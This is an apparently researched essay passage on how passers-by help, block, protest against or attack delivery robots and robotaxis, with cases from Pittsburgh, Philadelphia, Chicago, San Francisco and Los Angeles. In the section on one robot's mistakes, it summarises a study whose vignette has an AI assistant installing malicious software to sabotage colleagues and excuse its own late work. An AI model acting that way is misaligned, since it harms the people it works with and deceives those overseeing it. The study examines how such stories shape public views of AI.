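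Delivery robots get stuck on kerbs and in snow, and passers-by often free them. David Weinberg and colleagues saw this during a trial in Pittsburgh, described in *Sharing the Sidewalk* (2023). They also saw robots distract and obstruct people, and heard concerns about access for disabled people. Anna Dobrosovestnova and colleagues had earlier described people in Tallinn as willing to help robots stuck in the snow.

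Helping a stuck robot takes less courage than defending one from an attacker, because the helper doesn't have to confront anyone. It can also benefit the helper, since pushing aside a robot wedged across a narrow pavement clears the way. Observers who see only the push can't tell whether it came from sympathy, impatience or a wish to see the robot move again.

Help from passers-by also benefits the operator, which doesn't have to send an employee when someone lifts a robot out of the snow. People may be less willing to help once the robots are no longer a novelty, or if they believe the company is putting couriers out of work. A field study during a short trial cannot show whether people will keep helping.

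These studies also do not establish how many people walk past for every one who helps. Some who walk past may not realise that the robot is in trouble, as happened with the large white robot described earlier. A fair count would need footage from the robot's own cameras of everyone who passed while it was stuck.

### The arrest of Carolyn Marvin

On 14 October 2026, Carolyn Marvin stood in front of an Uber Eats delivery robot on a pavement in central Philadelphia to block its way. Marvin, 78, is a retired professor of communications at the University of Pennsylvania. She had regularly blocked the robots since they arrived in the city that spring, usually for a few minutes at a time, according to PhillyVoice's *A retired Penn professor has been blocking Uber Eats robots for months* (2026).

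This time she stayed for what she called "quite a long time". Police responding to a report of criminal mischief asked her to step aside so the robot could finish its delivery. She refused repeatedly, and they arrested her for disorderly conduct.

Marvin told PhillyVoice that she was protesting against corporations that "displace human delivery workers in order to enrich their own bottom line". She also regards standing on a pavement to protest as free speech, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects. Nothing she said suggests hostility to the robot itself or a wish to damage it.

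*78-Year-Old Woman Hauled Off In Handcuffs After Blocking Delivery Robot* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the witnesses only as a small crowd that watched the police order her to move. Their silence could mean support for Marvin, sympathy with the customer waiting for lunch, or curiosity. Many more people saw her in videos of her earlier encounters, which had circulated online.

If a passer-by called the police, then someone did step in on the side of the delivery. A call from the operator wouldn't show what the public approves of, since the company would be protecting its own business.

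Marvin faces one count of disorderly conduct. According to KYW Newsradio's *Retired Penn professor arrested for blocking delivery robot* (2026), she intends to fight the ticket. She has said she will block robots again. No outcome of the case seems to have been reported.

*This retired professor was arrested for blocking a delivery robot* (Sottile, 2026) reports that Marvin laughed as she told CNN she had thought she had "more rights than the robot". The joke is less far-fetched than it sounds, because a 2020 Pennsylvania law allows delivery robots on pavements and treats them as pedestrians for traffic purposes. The law does not make the robots moral patients, however, and the interests at stake in the arrest were those of the operator, the restaurant and the customer, not the robot's.

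FindLaw, a legal information site, describes how Dot, a DoorDash delivery robot, rolled into an area that a police SWAT team had closed off and did not leave when ordered to. A person who did this could be charged with obstruction, but a robot can't be, because the offence requires criminal intent.

People who hear about both incidents may conclude that the police favour machines, though the incidents differ in many ways and comparing them doesn't show this. An arrest is meant to show that blocking a robot is unacceptable, but onlookers who think the robot shouldn't be there may end up sympathising more with the person arrested. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, rebukes worked best when they came from someone with no stake in the matter, and onlookers who see the police clear the way for a company may doubt that they are neutral.

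### A pile-up in Chicago

Robots can also obstruct people. On Monday 31 August 2026, a woman out for a run in Chicago filmed several delivery robots clustered on the pavement and captioned the video "run route was crowded this morning". Coco, which operates the robots, blamed a deployment error that had sent several of them out of their station onto new routes at the same time.

According to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), Coco apologised to residents and said it had cleared its robots from the sidewalk within minutes, fixed the routing problem and added safeguards. Earlier in the year, a Coco robot and a Serve Robotics robot had each crashed into a bus shelter in the city.

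The runner's joking caption is the only reaction from anyone on the spot in the reports by ABC7 Chicago and ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A runner can step into the road to get around a row of robots across the pavement, but someone in a wheelchair may have to turn back, and would probably have written a less light-hearted caption.

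### Attacks on robotaxis

The most destructive incidents have involved driverless taxis. On 10 February 2024, during Lunar New Year celebrations in San Francisco's Chinatown, a crowd surrounded an empty Waymo car, smashed its windows and covered it in graffiti. Someone threw a firework inside, which set the car on fire.

A witness told Reuters that some people around the car had encouraged the attack, while others were shocked and began filming. Nobody stood up to the attackers, and the witness thought that nobody could have stood up to dozens of people. In Tan and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, one participant faced one confederate over a toy robot, and nearly everyone set the robot upright. Objecting in Chinatown would have been dangerous, and the cheering suggested that many people approved, so not everyone who stood by should be counted as a supporter.

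In June 2025, people set fire to several Waymo cars in Los Angeles during protests against immigration raids. The cars may have been targets because they were easy to stop and had nobody inside. Some people may also have seen them as surveillance devices or as symbols of wealthy technology companies. The burnings alone do not show which of these reasons mattered.

Other protesters have disrupted robots without damaging them. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco put traffic cones on the bonnets of robotaxis, which stopped the cars until someone removed the cones. Like Marvin, they delayed the machines to protest to the company and the authorities behind them, in this case over the cars' effect on safety and public transport.

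### Cruelty, vandalism, protest and obstruction

News reports often describe all these incidents as attacks on robots or a backlash against them, which hides differences that probably matter to people watching.

| Conduct | Example | What an onlooker might object to |
|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | People laugh as they kick a robot over | The attackers' character |
| Vandalism | A crowd burns an empty robotaxi | Damage to property and danger to people nearby |
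| Protest | Marvin stands in front of a delivery robot | The delay, or the cause itself |
| Obstruction for other reasons | Tourists taking photographs lean on the church robot's equipment | Carelessness, if anything |

The categories overlap. Burning a car can be both vandalism and protest, and a protester may enjoy it. Children who block a robot in a shopping mall are obstructing it, but for fun, and a passer-by might see this as anything from play to bullying.

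No experiment seems to have shown people all four kinds of conduct and compared their judgements. The closest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues' videos. Some clips made viewers talk about property and others made them talk about bullying, but the clips showed different robots as well as different conduct.

A better test would use a single clip of a woman standing in front of a delivery robot. Researchers could tell one group of viewers that she is protecting couriers' jobs, another that she is doing it for a laugh, and a third that the robot has blocked her way. A fourth group would get no explanation. Viewers would then say what they think of her, whether they would ask her to move, and how many people they think would approve. If the explanation changed their answers, counting "robot abuse" from videos alone would be misleading, because videos rarely show the motive.

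Motive also affects what onlookers could learn. Someone who sees Marvin and understands her reasons learns that some people object to replacing couriers with robots. They need not conclude that it is fine to be unkind to robots, still less to people. Arguments about cruelty, from Kant's onwards, barely apply to her, and Sparrow would find no obvious vice in what she did, since she neither enjoyed hurting anything nor pretended to.

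However, onlookers may not know why a person is standing silently in front of a robot, because it looks much the same whatever the motive. Those who walk past in the first minute will probably guess the reason. A placard would make the protest easier to recognise.

### One robot's mistakes and the reputation of the rest

People who dislike a robot may have had a bad experience with a different one. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), in *The AI Double Standard*, tested whether one AI's bad conduct lowers people's opinion of other AIs. In their first experiment, 720 US adults read about an assistant at a company, either a chatbot or a human. In the immoral version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment so that the damage would excuse its late work. Its colleagues' work suffered and many employees were scolded. In the neutral version, it installed ordinary software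 and nothing went wrong.

Participants then rated the assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, on how likely they were to act immorally, how likely they were to act morally, and how much moral concern they deserved. Those who had read about the sabotage rated both the assistant and the whole group worse on all three measures. The difference was about the same for chatbots and humans.

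The second experiment, with 684 participants, named the assistant Ezal and described it simply as an AI or a human. One AI's sabotage still lowered participants' ratings of AIs in general, but sabotage by one human did not lower their ratings of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as an outside group whose members are all alike.

The double standard concerns the group rather than the individual. Participants judged the chatbot more harshly than the human assistant in the first experiment, but they judged the AI saboteur less harshly than the human one in the second.

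This may not be prejudice. Most people have met thousands of humans but know far fewer AIs, so one story about sabotage can reasonably change their opinion of AIs more than their opinion of humanity. AIs can also share software, which makes a fault in one of them better evidence about the rest. In Chicago, for example, several Coco robots made the same mistake at the same time. It would be less reasonable to think worse of another company's robots, which run on different software, and least reasonable to think worse of a hospital's diagnostic AI.

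An assistant that sabotages its colleagues is also very different from a delivery robot with a routing error. Manoli and colleagues describe research on a more similar kind of failure by Longoni and colleagues, with 13 experiments and more than 3,000 participants. When an AI made a wrong decision in a government welfare programme, people generalised the failure to other AIs with similar jobs more than they generalised a human official's failure to other officials. An unintended mistake by one AI can therefore also affect how people judge others, at least those that do similar work.

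For bystanders, the loss of moral concern may matter most. A woman who sees a robot crash into a bus shelter might decide that robots in general deserve less consideration, and so be slower to object when a teenager kicks another company's robot the next day. This is a guess, because Manoli and colleagues measured opinions, not willingness to intervene. A study could test it by showing some people a robot that works properly and others one that blocks a wheelchair user, then staging mistreatment of a different robot.

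Manoli and colleagues, however, cite research in which people blamed service robots less for mistakes than they blamed the firms that used them. Marvin's complaint was also about corporations. A company whose robots cause trouble may therefore damage its own reputation and that of every other operator in the city.

### What made cities and companies change course

Cities have restricted robots, and companies have redesigned or withdrawn them. The reasons they have given mostly concern how the robots affect people, rather than public feeling about how people treat robots.

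San Francisco limited pavement delivery robots to a small number of test permits in December 2017, after pedestrian advocates argued that the machines would endanger people on busy streets. Toronto banned them from pavements in December 2021, after warnings about the risk to disabled people. In late 2025, a Chicago resident started a petition to pause the city's delivery-robot trial, with safety and accessibility among the main concerns, and thousands of people signed it.

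A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 triggered the largest withdrawal. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which then dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars that month, citing safety and the company's lack of openness about the crash. Cruise's owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

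| Decision | Main apparent cause | Did reactions to mistreatment of robots play a part? |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco's limits on delivery robots, 2017 | Pedestrian safety | No sign of it |
| Toronto's ban, 2021 | Access for disabled people | No sign of it |
| Suspension of Cruise, 2023 | A serious injury and how the company reported it | No sign of it |
| Waymo's pause in central Los Angeles, 2025 | Arson | The attacks did, but not onlookers' views of them |
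| Coco's new safeguards, 2026 | A routing error | No |
| Marvin's arrest, 2026 | Her refusal to let a robot pass | Only if an onlooker made the report |

The Chicago case shows why cause is hard to establish even when the order of events is clear. Coco says its staff cleared the robots within minutes, so the public video probably did not prompt that. It more likely prompted the apology, since a company has little reason to apologise to a whole city for a few minutes' disruption that nobody has filmed.

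Many of the people who prompted these decisions were affected by robots directly, such as a blind man who trips over one or a courier who loses work to one. They were not bystanders in the sense used here, which is people who watch somebody else deal with a robot. Bystanders might still influence a city indirectly. A councillor who sees people cheer the burning of a robotaxi may conclude that voters dislike robotaxis, or that robotaxis need more protection, and either conclusion could lead to a new rule. None of the decisions in the table shows this happening.

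Attacks have had a clearer effect on operations and design. Waymo stopped serving part of Los Angeles when people were burning its cars. In the Japanese mall, the researchers programmed their robot to move away from children who were likely to abuse it. After the church trial, Blair and colleagues recommended labelling the equipment and gluing down the microphone, which visitors had picked up or pressed like a button. They also suggested a light-hearted sign to explain what a robot is for. Their own sign, which described the research and its use of data, was so complicated that some people stood in front of the robot to read it and then left, while others gave up waiting.

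These changes protect the robot or make it easier to use, but they don't settle whether it should be there. An operator that treats every obstruction as vandalism will look for stronger materials and more cameras. Marvin objects to the job the robot does, so only a change in how the company employs people, or a public decision about it, would address her objection. A promise to protect couriers' jobs, however, would not stop a teenager from kicking a robot out of boredom.

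A city could treat these matters separately when it grants a permit. It might require enough clear pavement for a wheelchair, a phone number that reaches someone who can move a stuck robot, and a public log of incidents. FindLaw notes that DoorDash has staff who can take over remotely when its robot gets confused and local workers who can go to it. These staff are of little help to a person blocked on the pavement if they respond slowly.

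### How often it happens

Videos make mistreatment look common because people rarely share footage of uneventful deliveries. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 deliveries a day and people attack the robot in one of every 50,000. That would be 73 attacks a year, enough for a steady supply of clips, although 99.998% of deliveries would pass without one. Someone who knew the fleet only through those clips would badly misjudge the descriptive norm, meaning how people usually treat the robots.

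Conversely, a small trial can make attacks seem rarer than they are. If nobody attacks a robot in 300 trips, the true rate could still be as high as about one attack in 100 trips, which would be disastrous for a large fleet. (When an event has not occurred in *n* independent trips, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is roughly 3/*n*.)

None of the incidents described here was reported with the number of trips without trouble, and no operator seems to publish a rate of mistreatment per trip. Companies could calculate one, since they know how many deliveries their robots make and often have video of the incidents. They also have reasons not to publish it, because a high rate would worry investors and even a low one might encourage more mistreatment.

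The rate of antisocial behavior would depend heavily on what counts as antisocial. Lebrun and colleagues' tally would put it at 77% of the people who noticed their robot, because it includes those who ignored it. Counting only damage would leave out the insult in the church and Marvin's protest. A useful log would record separately whether people ignored, touched, insulted, blocked, damaged or helped the robot, and would include a motive only if someone stated it.

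Rates per trip can also be misleading, because some robots pass far more people than others. A robot on a busy shopping street may pass 500 people in one delivery, while one on a quiet road passes five. If one person in 10,000 kicks a robot, the first robot gets kicked about once in 20 trips and the second about once in 2,000. A company that compared these rates would wrongly conclude that the shoppers are a hundred times as aggressive, when people in both places behave the same way.

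Records of how passers-by treat robots should include help as well as abuse. HitchBOT, a hitchhiking robot built by Canadian researchers, is best known because someone destroyed it in Philadelphia in August 2015. The summer before, strangers who stopped to pick it up had driven it across Canada from Halifax to Victoria.
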